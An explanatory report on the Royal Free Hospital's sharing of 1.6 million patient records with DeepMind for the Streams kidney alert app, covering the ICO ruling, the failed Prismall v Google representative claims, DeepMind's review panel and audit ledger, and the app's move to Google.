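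### How Connecting Care told residents

Powles and Hodson compared the Trust's record with that of Connecting Care, an electronic system for Bristol, North Somerset and South Gloucestershire. It lets hospital staff, GPs and social care workers looking after the same person see a summary of one another's notes. Powles and Hodson describe it as a 2015 project, which is the date of the data sharing agreement they cite, but *Connecting Care*, a page by the local health partnership BNSSG Healthier Together, dates its first use to 2013.

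BNSSG ICB's *ICB Shared Care Records* (2023), a reply from the area's NHS board to a freedom of information request, states that the partners sent all residents over 16 a letter offering an opt-out when they created the shared care record. They also publicised it through leaflets, posters, a public website and notices on GP surgery screens. Anyone who objected could ring a free number or fill in a form.

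In August 2022, 3,089 living residents had active opt-outs, less than 1% of the population of Bristol alone. Some people may not have read the letter, and the board does not know what share of today's residents ever received one. The opt-out is also partial, hiding the record from most staff but not from those who protect vulnerable children and adults. Even so, the figure suggests that a hospital can tell people about a project of this kind without most of them opting out.

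Connecting Care was a working service for a whole region, while Streams was still undergoing small tests, which do not need everyone's records. Powles and Hodson thought that Connecting Care had the better reason to include a whole population, since any resident might need care from several organisations. Even so, its organisers took more trouble to inform people. Sending patients a letter with an opt-out is much easier than asking all 1.6 million for consent, which DeepMind had argued was impractical. Powles and Hodson believed that a letter or email would have prevented much of the later trouble.

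### The ruling of 3 July 2017

The ICO responded quickly at first and had contacted the Trust with questions by 12 May 2016, according to *Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter from the National Data Guardian, Caldicott, to the Trust's chief executive. The campaign group medConfidential, which published *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*, complained to the ICO and to Caldicott that June. In December, at the Commissioner's request, Caldicott agreed that the ICO would lead the inquiry and that she would advise it on confidentiality. In an article published before the outcome, Powles and Hodson complained of an "inexcusable institutional delay".

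Denham, the Commissioner, announced her decision in a letter to the Trust on 3 July 2017, and published it with an undertaking for the Trust to sign. The decision covered the testing of the app in 2015 and 2016, not its use on the wards. She found that the Trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles.

**Principle 1: fair and lawful processing.** A controller had to tell people what it would do with their data. It also had to meet a condition in Schedule 2 of the Act and, for sensitive data such as health records, another in Schedule 3. The Trust had done neither, according to *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017), an account of the letter by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to Digital Health, Denham gave the example of a patient arriving at accident and emergency, who would not expect a third party to have access to their data to test a new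 mobile app. She also rejected the argument that testing was direct care, so the Trust could not rely on implied consent.

The Trust had to establish a proper legal basis for the project and for any future trial, and explain how it would respect the duty of confidentiality in those trials. Denham had found its original legal basis wrong but did not specify a correct one. Hogan Lovells' *Focus on Google DeepMind under the GDPR's Lens* notes that she left open whether hospitals could test software with patients' data, as a question that needed more thought and that the Trust should consider in a fuller impact assessment.

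Principle 3 requires data to be adequate, relevant and not excessive. In the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, a blog post published with the ruling, Denham wrote that her office had not "been persuaded" that the Trust needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. As she worded it, the Trust had to justify the number and had failed to do so. Some law firms reported a stronger finding. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017), for example, reports that she found the disclosure was not necessary or proportionate.

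Mishcon de Reya noticed that this finding was unusual in applying "excessive" to the total amount of data about everyone. The Act did not explain whether the word meant that or the amount of data about each person. A hospital using the per-person reading would ask whether an old X-ray report is relevant to a kidney alert. Denham asked why so many people's records were involved at all, which was much harder for the Trust to answer because the tests used the data of only 200 to 300 patients, by Hughes's later estimate.

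Denham also found a breach of Principle 6, which covers respect for people's rights. Section 10 of the Act gave people a right to object to the use of their data, and Denham reasoned that patients who did not know about the tests could not object to them. This breach added little to the first, since both arose because patients were not told, but it shows that the timing of the opt-out mattered, because patients could not use it during the first two rounds of tests. The undertaking required the Trust to complete a privacy impact assessment with specific steps to keep patients informed.

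**Principle 7: appropriate technical and organisational measures.** This principle was mainly about security, but it also required a controller to have an adequate contract with its processor. Denham found a breach because the 2015 agreement did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind would process "only the minimal possible data" for limited purposes. No records had leaked, and Suleyman and King (2017) noted in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned* that nobody had raised any issue about the safety or security of the data.

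She was also concerned that the Trust had carried out its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data. She presumably meant the finished document, since the Trust had begun work on it in October 2015. The contracts of November 2016 had already dealt with some weaknesses in the first agreement, so the undertaking concentrated on the assessment, which Inside Privacy called its main feature.

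The last requirement was that the Trust commission an audit of the trial as a whole and share the results with the ICO, which could publish them. This requirement led to the Linklaters report of 2018.

### Why there was no fine

Mishcon de Reya thought a fine close to the maximum of £500,000 would have been natural, given how serious the breaches were and how sensitive the data was. The firm wondered whether other organisations would conclude that the regulator did not take breaches on this scale very seriously.

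According to A&O Shearman, the ICO could fine an organisation only if its breach was likely to cause people serious harm or distress. The firm doubted that the Trust's failures met that test, which would explain why the Trust was not fined. A reader of Digital Health contrasted the case with that of another trust, which had received a very large fine after a contractor failed to destroy its old hard drives and they turned up on eBay. She thought the Royal Free's breach looked more deliberate and deserved no gentler treatment. But the difference in outcome makes sense under the test that A&O Shearman described. Strangers could have bought the drives and read their contents, whereas the Royal Free's records sat on encrypted servers and the tests exposed them to very few people.

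The explanation is stronger for damage than for distress. Many people would be upset to learn that a technology company held a record of, for example, their abortion, even if nobody there had read it. It is uncertain whether such distress would have been likely and substantial enough to justify a fine, and a fine would have given the Trust grounds to appeal to a tribunal. There was also a practical objection to a fine, because the ICO passes the money to the Treasury. A penalty would have returned a public hospital's money to the government without any of it going to the patients.

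Lewis Silkin's *Could a timely PIA have helped save the Royal Free* observes that the ICO asked the Trust for an undertaking, which is a promise, instead of serving an enforcement notice, a formal order that falls between a promise and a fine. The ICO welcomed the Trust's cooperation, and the Trust had already replaced the contract and begun to inform patients. However, much of the undertaking only committed the Trust to things the law already required, such as having a legal basis.

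### Why DeepMind could keep the data

The undertaking allowed Streams to keep using the records while the Trust made the changes, which surprised some critics. In May 2017 medConfidential had argued that if the company had no legal basis for holding the data, "the data must be deleted". In October 2016, before the app was in use, Caldicott had proposed suggesting that the Trust take the records back.

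By July 2017, however, the tests Denham had found fault with were over. Doctors and nurses were now using the app to care for patients, and the Trust could make a much better case for implied consent to that use. The ruling came in the middle of the 18-week trial, when the app was producing about 18 alerts a day. Deleting the data would have stopped those alerts, and if live use was lawful, the Trust could then have sent the same records again.

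This is a good reason to keep the data of patients who might need an alert, but a weaker one for keeping the records of people who had not been to the hospital for years. The Trust had supplied all 1.6 million people's records for a test that did not justify it, and because the ICO accepted continued use, DeepMind did not have to give any of them up. ICO staff later questioned whether implied consent could cover so many people, but the records stayed in the app in the meantime.

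### Whether DeepMind was only a processor

Denham ruled against the Trust alone because she saw its relationship with DeepMind as "one of a data controller to a data processor", in words quoted by A&O Shearman. The Act allowed the ICO to fine a controller, while a processor was accountable to the controller under their contract. The Trust gave the undertaking, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that DeepMind also committed itself to the outside audit.

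Classifying DeepMind as a processor also meant that the Royal Free did not need a separate legal ground for giving it the records, because a processor legally acts on the hospital's behalf. If DeepMind had been a controller as well, it would have needed its own justification for holding the records, and the ICO could have taken action against it directly.

Powles and Hodson argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller because it helped decide the purposes and manner of processing. To show that it helped decide the manner, they pointed out that DeepMind stored, structured, formatted and tested the records and decided how to present them to clinicians. The Trust had hired DeepMind to do work that the Trust could not do itself, and in its answers to investigators and freedom of information requests, the Trust had never shown any specific understanding of how DeepMind did that work.

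This is the less convincing half of their case. Most hospitals know less about their suppliers' software than the suppliers do, and if that made a supplier a controller, almost every software company in the NHS would be one. Their argument about purposes is stronger. The 2015 agreement would have allowed DeepMind to build tools for any condition, and the company clearly had plans of its own. In July 2016 Suleyman told a health conference that Streams was the start of a "broader patient-centric collaboration platform". He spoke of combining data from hospitals' many separate databases, and said DeepMind had had some success in starting to think about this with the Royal Free.

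DeepMind's plans would have made it a controller only if it had used the records for them, and Powles and Hodson had no evidence that it had. They replied that the contract mattered more than the parties' conduct, because the Act required a written contract under which the processor acts only on instructions. They thought the 2015 agreement fell short of this, partly because it did not mention what either side would pay or receive, which is normally essential to a contract in English law. But elsewhere they insisted that a company's status depends on substance and not on what a document calls it, which would mean that a poor contract cannot settle whether DeepMind was a controller.

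In June 2016 Caldicott also asked the Trust why it appeared to have used a contract between two controllers. The Trust replied that it had drafted the agreement with DeepMind, with reference to the Act and the ICO's guidance, and that it contained everything the law required of a processor contract. But in October she wrote to Denham as National Data Guardian that the agreement seemed to contain elements of a deal between controllers and so lacked some of the necessary controls.

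Denham accepted part of this criticism. She found the contract inadequate under the seventh principle but still regarded DeepMind as a processor. These conclusions are consistent, because a hospital can supervise a supplier properly under a bad contract. However, there is little evidence of such supervision in the earliest months. Denham wrote that the Trust had kept its responsibilities as controller "throughout my office's investigation", which began only in spring 2016. Suleyman and King read the undertaking as confirming that DeepMind had acted on the Trust's instructions from start to finish. But when Powles and Hodson later asked the Trust for those instructions, it could produce only the agreement.

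The argument continued after the ruling, and Hogan Lovells reported that some commentators thought DeepMind was a controller once the app was live, though probably not during the tests. The ICO's view of the tests is reasonable on the available evidence, because nobody has shown that DeepMind used the records for anything but Streams. But that view depends on the companies' account of what they did with the data.

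A&O Shearman went further and called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring". If the Trust had written and tested the app itself, it would still have used patients' records without telling them and without a valid legal basis. This usefully corrects the idea that the Trust broke the law because it worked with Google, but it does not cover everything in the ruling. The Commissioner could not have made a finding about the contract without an outside company, and Denham's example of the emergency patient depended on access by a third party. Patients might well expect a hospital's own staff to check a new system with real results, so who tests it affects what they would reasonably expect, even if it does not decide the legal question.

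### What DeepMind and the Trust admitted

Suleyman and King published their response on the day of the ruling. They wrote that in 2015 the company had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS" and its rules on patient records, and had also misjudged how much people might fear a large technology company's involvement in health. They had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians, not as something they should answer to patients for. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," they wrote. They also called it a mistake not to have publicised the work when it began.

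This was a marked change of tone from seven weeks earlier, when King and his colleagues had complained to a journal that it was "misleading" to say nobody had informed the patients. Suleyman and King conceded failures of openness and a poorly detailed contract, but they described the legal findings as being "about the Royal Free" and did not say that DeepMind had been wrong to hold the records.

They listed several improvements, including publishing the contracts for later NHS projects and writing a strategy for involving patients. They also claimed credit for inviting nine outside reviewers to scrutinise the company's health work "long before any regulatory or media criticism". DeepMind had announced the reviewers in February 2016, about two months before the *New Scientist* report. According to Powles and Hodson, the reviewers first met in June, after the criticism had begun. The reviewers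 had not published their first report when the ICO ruled.

The Trust accepted the findings and said it was now doing much more to keep patients informed. It also assured them that their information had "never been used for anything other than delivering patient care or ensuring their safety". Nothing has emerged to contradict this, but it does not address Denham's ruling that safety testing did not count as care and needed its own legal basis. The Trust had been more defiant when Caldicott's similar opinion leaked that May. It then quoted one of its patient governors, David Myers, a kidney patient for 25 years, who said he would expect the hospital to test any new service thoroughly before using it. He was probably right about what many patients want, but the ICO's complaint was that the Trust had not told them how it was testing.

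Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, which promotes public discussion of health records, welcomed the ruling and was glad that both partners had recognised their mistakes. She said the lessons were about openness, public engagement and using no more data than necessary.

### The closure in July 2019

The ICO took another two years to finish. The Trust released its audit in the summer of 2018, but the audit did not settle how the duty of confidentiality applied, and Denham asked for Caldicott's view before closing the case.

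In July 2019 the ICO announced that the Trust had completed everything required of it. Caldicott reported the following month that there were no outstanding concerns "relating to data protection law". That wording did not cover confidentiality, on which she publicly disagreed with the auditors the same day. The closure meant that the Trust had corrected its current arrangements, but the finding that the tests had been unlawful still stood. Patients received no compensation as a result and would have to go to court to get it.

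## Why the patients' claim for damages failed

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, twice went to court for that compensation. He sued Google UK Limited and DeepMind, but not the Trust. His solicitors were Mishcon de Reya, which had questioned the lack of a fine in 2017.

Prismall issued the first claim on 28 September 2021, for breach of data protection law. That November the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, a case about iPhones, and Prismall dropped his claim on 31 January 2022.

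### What *Lloyd v Google* changed

Richard Lloyd had sued Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users for tracking them through their phones' web browser. He argued for £750 each, a total of over £3 billion (Forsters, 2021). He argued that every user had lost control of their data and deserved compensation for that loss alone, and he did not plan to prove anything about any individual user.

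The Supreme Court disagreed because the Data Protection Act 1998 offered compensation only for "damage", which the court took to mean financial loss, injury or distress. Each user would have had to prove one of these. Even if loss of control had counted, the court thought any harm was trivial for the people in Lloyd's group who had visited one participating website once and never received a targeted advert.

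Prismall's first claim relied on the same Act. His second, issued on 28 April 2022, relied on misuse of private information, for which courts can award damages solely for loss of control over the information, as they had for victims of phone hacking by Mirror newspapers. This avoided the problem of what "damage" meant in the Act, but Prismall still had to show that every patient had suffered more than trivial harm.

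### Suing on behalf of 1.6 million people

Both claims were representative actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone who has "the same interest" in the case. The others do not have to agree to the claim or know about it, but the result normally binds them. Prismall could therefore sue on behalf of 1.6 million people, although he did not know who most of them were. A litigation funder, LCM Funding, backed the second claim.

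He had few alternatives. A group litigation order requires every claimant to sign up, and Lord Leggatt, who gave the leading judgment in *Lloyd*, thought that uneconomic for claims worth a few hundred pounds each. Competition law is the only area in which Parliament has created a full class action, which lets people win damages without proving their individual losses.

The same-interest rule is meant to ensure that whoever brings the case protects everyone else's interests. It works well when everyone's loss can be calculated in the same way. If a company wrongly charges a million customers the same £5 fee, a court can award each of them £5 without hearing from any of them. Clarke Willmott's *Court of Appeal allows secret commissions claim to proceed* describes a representative action by clients of Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, over commissions it had not disclosed. The High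 Court judge let that claim continue because the clients had all accepted the firm's standard terms, and the Court of Appeal agreed that it could go ahead.

Privacy claims depend much more on each claimant's circumstances. A claimant must first have had a reasonable expectation that the information would stay private. The court then weighs that expectation against the defendant's reasons for using the information. The misuse must also be serious enough to justify a claim. These judgments depend on what the information was, who already knew it and how its use affected the claimant.

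Prismall's barristers tried to avoid this problem by leaving out individual circumstances. They asked only for compensation for the minimum harm that every patient had suffered, and said that anyone who wanted more could leave the group and sue separately. They also accepted that all 1.6 million people needed a realistic prospect of winning.

### The patient with the weakest case

Suppose Helen has HIV and failing kidneys. She visited the Royal Free Hospital every few weeks for four years, and the Trust sent DeepMind hundreds of messages about her, containing information such as blood results, doctors' notes and diagnosis codes. Suppose another patient, Tom, went to the hospital's emergency department once, in 2014, with a sore ankle. He gave the receptionist his name and part of his address, posted about his ankle on social media while he waited, and went home without seeing a doctor. DeepMind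 received a message saying that he had arrived.

Helen would have a strong case if she sued alone. But if Prismall relies on her HIV diagnosis, which Tom does not share, the two do not have the same interest and the action cannot continue. If he leaves the diagnosis out, Helen's claim is reduced to what she and Tom have in common, which is that the Trust sent DeepMind a record of a hospital visit without asking. The court must then treat her case as no better than Tom's, so if he would lose, she does too. Evans (2024), in *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, calls this "one out all out". He wrongly describes Streams as a machine learning application.

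At the High Court, Williams described the weakest possible claimant in eleven points. The most important were:

- The patient went to one of the Trust's hospitals once, for nothing sensitive, and the visit produced no further records.
- The message contained a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the medical problem.
- Information about the visit was already public, perhaps because the patient had posted it on social media.
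- DeepMind stored the message securely for up to 12 months before patient care required it, and nobody looked at it.
- The patient was not upset, and the only harm was the loss of control itself.

Few patients can have fully matched this description. Linklaters had found an average of more than 100 messages per patient, although frequent visitors will have raised that average. But Hughes said that people often registered at the emergency department and left before anyone saw them, and some of them had probably mentioned it online.

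Denham had objected to the testing partly because the Trust shared so many people's records. In court, the size of the group did not strengthen Prismall's case and, if anything, weakened it, because a larger group is more likely to include someone like Tom.

### The High Court's reasons

In October 2022 Google and DeepMind asked the court to end the case before trial. Williams had to decide whether the claim was bound to fail.

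Timothy Pitt-Payne, Prismall's lead barrister, argued that even Tom had a good claim. In his view, anything a hospital learns through treating a patient is private, however mundane, unless the hospital uses it for direct care. If Williams had accepted this, the differences between patients would have mattered much less.

She agreed that the medical setting was highly relevant but rejected a rule that covered every record. Such a rule could make a hospital liable for posting a letter with nothing sensitive in it to the wrong address. She also saw no reason why a fact that a patient had already made public should become private again once it was in a medical record. She therefore held that the claimant with the weakest case had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy or of reaching the necessary level of seriousness.

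Williams partly agreed with Prismall about direct care. The Trust had sent the records about 16 months before Streams went live, and she thought he had a realistic prospect of showing that this early transfer, and some of the storage that followed, were not direct care. But she held that the tests on 200 to 300 patients were "clearly an aspect of direct care", to which those patients had given implied consent. She found Caldicott's letter to the ICO too sweeping because it treated everything before the launch the same way.

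This supports the Trust on a point that both Caldicott and the ICO had decided against it. However, Williams considered only patients whom the kidney team was already treating, and she relied on Hughes's account of the tests, which no one had challenged at a trial.

Even if Prismall had proved misuse, Williams thought the weakest claimant would have received only nominal damages. DeepMind would have needed the records before the launch anyway, so the court could have compensated patients only for the extra months of storage. Prismall's barristers never suggested a figure for the minimum award. Google's barrister said this was because any realistic figure would be trivial. An award of even £10 each would still have totalled £16 million.

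Prismall asked to redraft the claim for a smaller group. Williams refused, partly because any new group would also have a member whose case was weakest. People who had died before the transfer would be easy to exclude, but it would be much harder to exclude everyone who had revealed too much online, especially when nobody knew who most of the patients were. She struck out the claim on 19 May 2023.

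### The Court of Appeal's reasons

Williams also refused permission to appeal, but Lord Justice Warby granted it, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of Prismall's barristers. Warby had been the first judge to reject Lloyd's claim against Google.

The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *Prismall v Google* (2024) on 11 December. The judges put more emphasis than Williams had on the privacy of medical records. They began from the position that patients can normally expect any identifiable information in their medical notes to stay private, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains. But they agreed with Williams that this is not always so, and that some messages about a patient would not be serious enough to support a claim.

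The claim failed mainly because some patients had made their information public. Google and DeepMind showed the court press interviews that Prismall and another patient had given about their health. Prismall gave his to support an organ donation campaign, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Court of Appeal considers the test for CPR 19.8 representative actions*. Panopticon reports that the judges found it distasteful to use these interviews against the patients but accepted that publicity was relevant.

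The judges did not say that a patient who reveals one thing gives up privacy in everything else. A patient who gave an interview about her kidneys could still expect the hospital to keep her HIV diagnosis private. But because this was a representative action, the court had to consider a patient whose only record was about something they had already made public.

Prismall now proposed a narrower definition of the group, which would have required each patient's record to contain more detail. The new definition still included people who had publicised their treatment, so it would not have solved the main problem. The judges concluded that a representative action for misuse of private information is "always going to be very difficult to bring".

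### What the courts did not decide

Neither court decided whether the Trust had sent the records lawfully, or whether Google and DeepMind had received and stored them lawfully. The Court of Appeal stressed that it was not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims. Both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if patients brought them in time. The judges also noted that the Trust had not used the section 251 procedure.

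The courts did not settle all the facts. Pitt-Payne argued from the ICO's letter that DeepMind had used all 1.6 million patients' data in the tests. Williams accepted Hughes's much lower figure, and the Court of Appeal said it did not need to resolve the dispute. The claim never covered the live use of Streams.

Individual patients may now be too late to sue. The usual time limit for this kind of claim is six years, though the period can start later if a defendant concealed the facts. Prismall brought his first claim one day before the sixth anniversary of the 2015 agreement, and his second one day before the sixth anniversary of the *New Scientist* report. The timing of the second suggests that his lawyers were counting from the day patients could first have learned what had happened. He lost his appeal more than eight years after that report. Helen would also have to pay for her own case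 against Google, and in English courts the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs.

### Whether the result was fair

Damages are meant to compensate for harm, and it is hard to see what harm Tom suffered. If Prismall had won, NHS hospitals could also have faced similar claims over minor mistakes with large numbers of records. Lawyers who advise businesses welcomed the outcome. Hill Dickinson's *Court of Appeal supports strike out of representative action* (2025) says that the decision gives companies more clarity and reduces their risk of mass privacy claims.

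However, the decision left people like Helen without compensation because other patients had weaker claims. Panopticon points out that even if 99.9% of people would keep a piece of information private, the few who share it can defeat the claim for everyone. This criticism is fair, although the blog's writers belong to the same chambers as Prismall's barristers.

The courts' reliance on social media is the least convincing part of their reasoning. Tom posted about his ankle to tell his friends, which doesn't mean he agreed that the hospital could send his record to a technology company. But the claim would probably have failed even without this point. Tom would still have been asking for damages because DeepMind had stored his name, part of his address and the fact that he had visited a hospital, and nobody at DeepMind had looked at that information.

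In *Lloyd*, Lord Leggatt had suggested a two-stage alternative for such cases. A representative could first ask the court to declare that the defendant had broken the law, and individuals could then claim damages for their own losses. This might have given the Royal Free patients a ruling on at least some of the questions about lawfulness. Neither Lloyd nor Prismall tried it, because the first stage would bring in no money and each person's claim would then be expensive to prove. The courts never reached the question of lawfulness, partly because of how these cases are funded.

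*Prismall v Google*, by Hausfeld, a law firm that acts for claimants, argues that the government should look again at extending the class action system for competition law to data protection. That system lets a court award damages to a whole group without assessing each person's loss.

ICLR's *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, an entry in a database of law reports, lists only the High Court and Court of Appeal judgments. 5 Essex Chambers' *End of the road for representative information law claims* (2025) predicted that the appeal ruling would probably end representative actions over personal information.

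Large claims over personal data can still go ahead under competition law. One Essex Court's *Meta's user damages appeal dismissed by the Court of Appeal* (2026) describes *Meta v Gormsen*, a class action alleging that Meta abused its market power by making people give up data about their activity elsewhere to use Facebook. In 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to rule out "user damages", based on what a company would have had to pay for permission to use the data. The trial is due to start in October 2028. This route would have done little to help the Royal Free patients, who had not signed up to any Google service to get treatment and whose complaint was about a hospital sharing their records.

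## How control passed from DeepMind to Google

In 2019 Google took over the Streams app, its team and most of its hospital contracts from DeepMind. When Prismall first went to court in September 2021, Google had just confirmed that it would close the app. DeepMind had told the public since 2016 that it would keep hospital records apart from Google, so critics called the takeover a broken promise. Whether they were right depends on what DeepMind had promised and what Google received.

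### What DeepMind promised

DeepMind's promise existed in several versions. Powles and Hodson recorded the fullest one, that the Royal Free's data would "never be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". By 2018 the company's website said that the data would never be "connected to Google accounts or services", which left out "products". A 2016 BBC article, which Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* recalls, reported more simply that DeepMind was making sure the data wasn't shared with Google.

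All three versions of the promise rule out the use that people feared most, which was Google matching hospital records to its users' accounts to target adverts. If Google matched a patient's Gmail account to her record of treatment for alcoholism, for example, it could use the diagnosis to decide which adverts to show her. The 2016 agreements restricted combining the patient data with other data, so the Trust could have enforced that part of the promise in court.

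The versions differ on whether Google could one day run Streams itself. If it did, the diagnosis would not be attached to anyone's Gmail account, but Google would hold the data and Streams would be a Google product.

This seemed unlikely while DeepMind was Google's sister company and not part of it. As further safeguards, DeepMind offered a panel of outside reviewers and a planned log that would let hospitals check every use of their data.

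### The review panel's first year

DeepMind announced its Independent Review Panel in February 2016, when it launched its health division, DeepMind Health. (Silicon UK wrongly describes the panel as a result of the ICO's ruling, which came more than a year later.) The panel set out its terms in its first annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017). Its nine unpaid members included the chair, Julian Huppert, a former MP, and Donal O'Donoghue, the kidney specialist who had worked on the estimate of 40,000 deaths. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year to spend on a secretariat and on any experts it chose. Members signed no confidentiality agreement and could talk to the press freely. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year.

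DeepMind gave the panel's nine outside members a degree of freedom that few technology companies have allowed. But Mustafa Suleyman had picked all nine, DeepMind funded the panel, and the panel could not stop the company from doing anything.

The panel's first report came out on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO's ruling. The panel hired Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve to do the legal analysis, and he read the unredacted contracts. He concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and he found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. Any legal problem with the testing was therefore a matter for the Trust. Because the panel's role was to review DeepMind and not the hospital, it declined to comment on the main issue in the case, which was whether the hospital should have sent the records.

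The panel also paid a security firm, First Base Technologies, to test the app and its servers for two weeks. The testers found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel wrote that DeepMind did not share its data with Google "as far as we can ascertain", but thought the public would continue to suspect otherwise and that this suspicion could hold back useful work. Wainman had similarly criticised DeepMind for not doing enough to calm fears about Google combining the data with its own. The panel told DeepMind to develop a public engagement strategy urgently.

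After a press briefing, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* reported that the independent reviewers did not seem entirely sure how the company applied AI to health data. This matters less for Streams, which used no AI, than for DeepMind's research with other hospitals. DeepMind welcomed the reviewers' scrutiny. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said the company had chosen people who "could be angry and critical".

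### The Verifiable Data Audit

A hospital that gives records to a company usually has to trust the company's account of how it uses them. DeepMind already logged each access, but in principle whoever runs a log can edit it. In March 2017, DeepMind announced a way to address this problem. *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017) describes it. Ben Laurie was DeepMind's head of security and transparency.

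Each time DeepMind's systems used a piece of patient data, they would record in a ledger what they had used and why. An entry might show that the software had checked a blood test against the NHS formula for kidney injury. The system could add entries but never delete them.

The protection against tampering comes from a calculation called a cryptographic hash. It turns any text into a short code, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different code. Nobody can feasibly find a second text that gives the same code. A structure called a Merkle tree combines these codes. Suppose the ledger has four entries, and H stands for the hash calculation:

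- The system calculates a code for each entry: h1, h2, h3 and h4.
- It combines them in pairs: h12 = H(h1, h2) and h34 = H(h3, h4).
- It combines the results into a single code for the whole ledger: root = H(h12, h34).

The hospital keeps its own copy of the root. Suppose entry 3 records an engineer opening a patient's file without permission, and someone at the company later rewrites it as a routine test. This changes h3, which changes h34 and then the root. The root no longer matches the hospital's copy, so the hospital knows that someone has altered the ledger.

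The tree also makes checking quick. To confirm that entry 3 is genuine, an auditor needs only the entry itself, h4, h12 and the root. For a ledger with a million entries, the auditor would need about 20 codes instead of the other 999,999 entries.

News reports compared the ledger to blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, which also keeps a record that nobody can secretly rewrite. But Bitcoin has no central authority, so its users spend huge amounts of electricity on calculations to agree on the record. Health services already have institutions, such as hospitals, that people trust to check a ledger, so they don't need these calculations.

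Hospital staff would have been able to search the ledger as events happened and set alarms for anything unusual. Patients might eventually have had access too. Practice Business' *AI set to transform patients’ health records* reports that Nicola Perrin, then at the Wellcome Trust, thought the ledger could help with a main criticism of the Royal Free project, that it was hard to tell whether a company was using data for care or for research.

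A Merkle tree proves that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the entries are complete. If a program copied the records without writing to the ledger, the root would still match. Suleyman and Laurie listed this as one of three big technical challenges. They proposed using mathematical proofs about the software, and expert audits of the code and the data centre, to show that every access left an entry. The ledger would also preserve any false reason entered for an access.

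DeepMind hoped to have the first parts working by the end of 2017. In June 2018 it was still building the system, according to *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). The company did not mention the project when it announced the move to Google five months later, or when the move was complete.

### The questions of June 2018

Much of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second report, published in June 2018, was about money and Google. The panel wrote 12 principles for the company to follow, including reasonable profits, openness about contracts and support for competition, and planned to measure DeepMind against them every year (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). It praised the company's work with patients, which had changed more than anything else since the first report, but found "a very notable gap" in what DeepMind told people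 about its relationship with Google.

It was also unclear how DeepMind Health expected to make money. TechCrunch reported that hospitals were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years. The panel considered whether DeepMind might charge hospitals later or use its NHS experience to earn money abroad. It also considered whether DeepMind Health might not be meant to make a profit at all, and exist to improve Alphabet's image or bring customers to other Google services such as cloud storage. The panel saw no sign of a plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts it had read restricted both. But it warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda if the company did not explain itself.

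DeepMind told the panel that in the near term it would charge "a fair fee", tied where possible to better results for patients. In his response, King said that the company was still working out its longer-term business model and that its first priority had been to prove the technology worked.

The panel also asked whether DeepMind might gain too much power over its customers, since a cheap app can become expensive if a hospital cannot easily replace it. It was reassured because Streams used open standards, which let other companies' software read the same data, and because DeepMind planned to build features as separate modules that a hospital could swap for a rival's.

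The panel asked whether DeepMind Health could resist an instruction from its owner, Alphabet, to do something it had promised not to do, and what would happen if the current managers left. The law and the contracts would still apply, but DeepMind had made commitments that went further than the law required, and the panel wondered, "could this all be ended?" It urged the company to entrench its separation from Alphabet more firmly.

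The panel had also noticed a problem with DeepMind's promise never to connect data to Google services. DeepMind's breast screening research was going to use a Google cloud service, and some people might think this already broke the promise. The panel thought Google's cloud was very secure and did not object to its use. It wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant, specify which data could ever go to other parts of Alphabet, and find ways to make its public commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

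King answered that DeepMind would look for ways to clarify the binding legal terms of its NHS partnerships, and pointed out that hospitals stayed in control of the data. This was a partial answer at best, because the panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding.

### The announcement of November 2018

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to bring the app to far more hospitals. The team would become part of the organisation run by David Feinberg, the former head of the American healthcare group Geisinger, whom Google had just hired to lead its health work. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, and his two colleagues wanted the app to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere",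 but Streams still ran the fixed NHS formula.

According to Silicon UK, the staff who worked on Streams and on testing algorithms in hospitals moved to Google, while those doing health research stayed at DeepMind. The Streams team remained in London under Dominic King.

After the announcement, Research Professional News reported that DeepMind would also wind up the panel. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel had overseen "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and was unlikely to suit a global project. That was a poor reason to have no panel at all, especially as the hospitals using Streams were all in England, though it might have been a reason to add members from other countries.

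In the previous months, the panel had prepared to continue for years. It had recruited three new members, agreed on terms of up to three years and accepted a yearly payment of £6,157 for each reviewer. It had also accepted some limits on its independence. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and reviewers would give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. Huppert had already stepped down as chair under the panel's term limit. The panel never carried out its next yearly check against the 12 principles.

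### Five trusts sign and one declines

The announcement did not transfer any contracts. DeepMind stressed that its existing contracts, and the data it processed under them, could not simply move to Google. *Google and DeepMind are playing fast and loose with society's trust*, an otherwise hostile City A.M. article, acknowledged this. Each hospital had to agree to a transfer. One way to transfer a contract is novation, which replaces one party with another and requires the consent of everyone involved, so any hospital could refuse.

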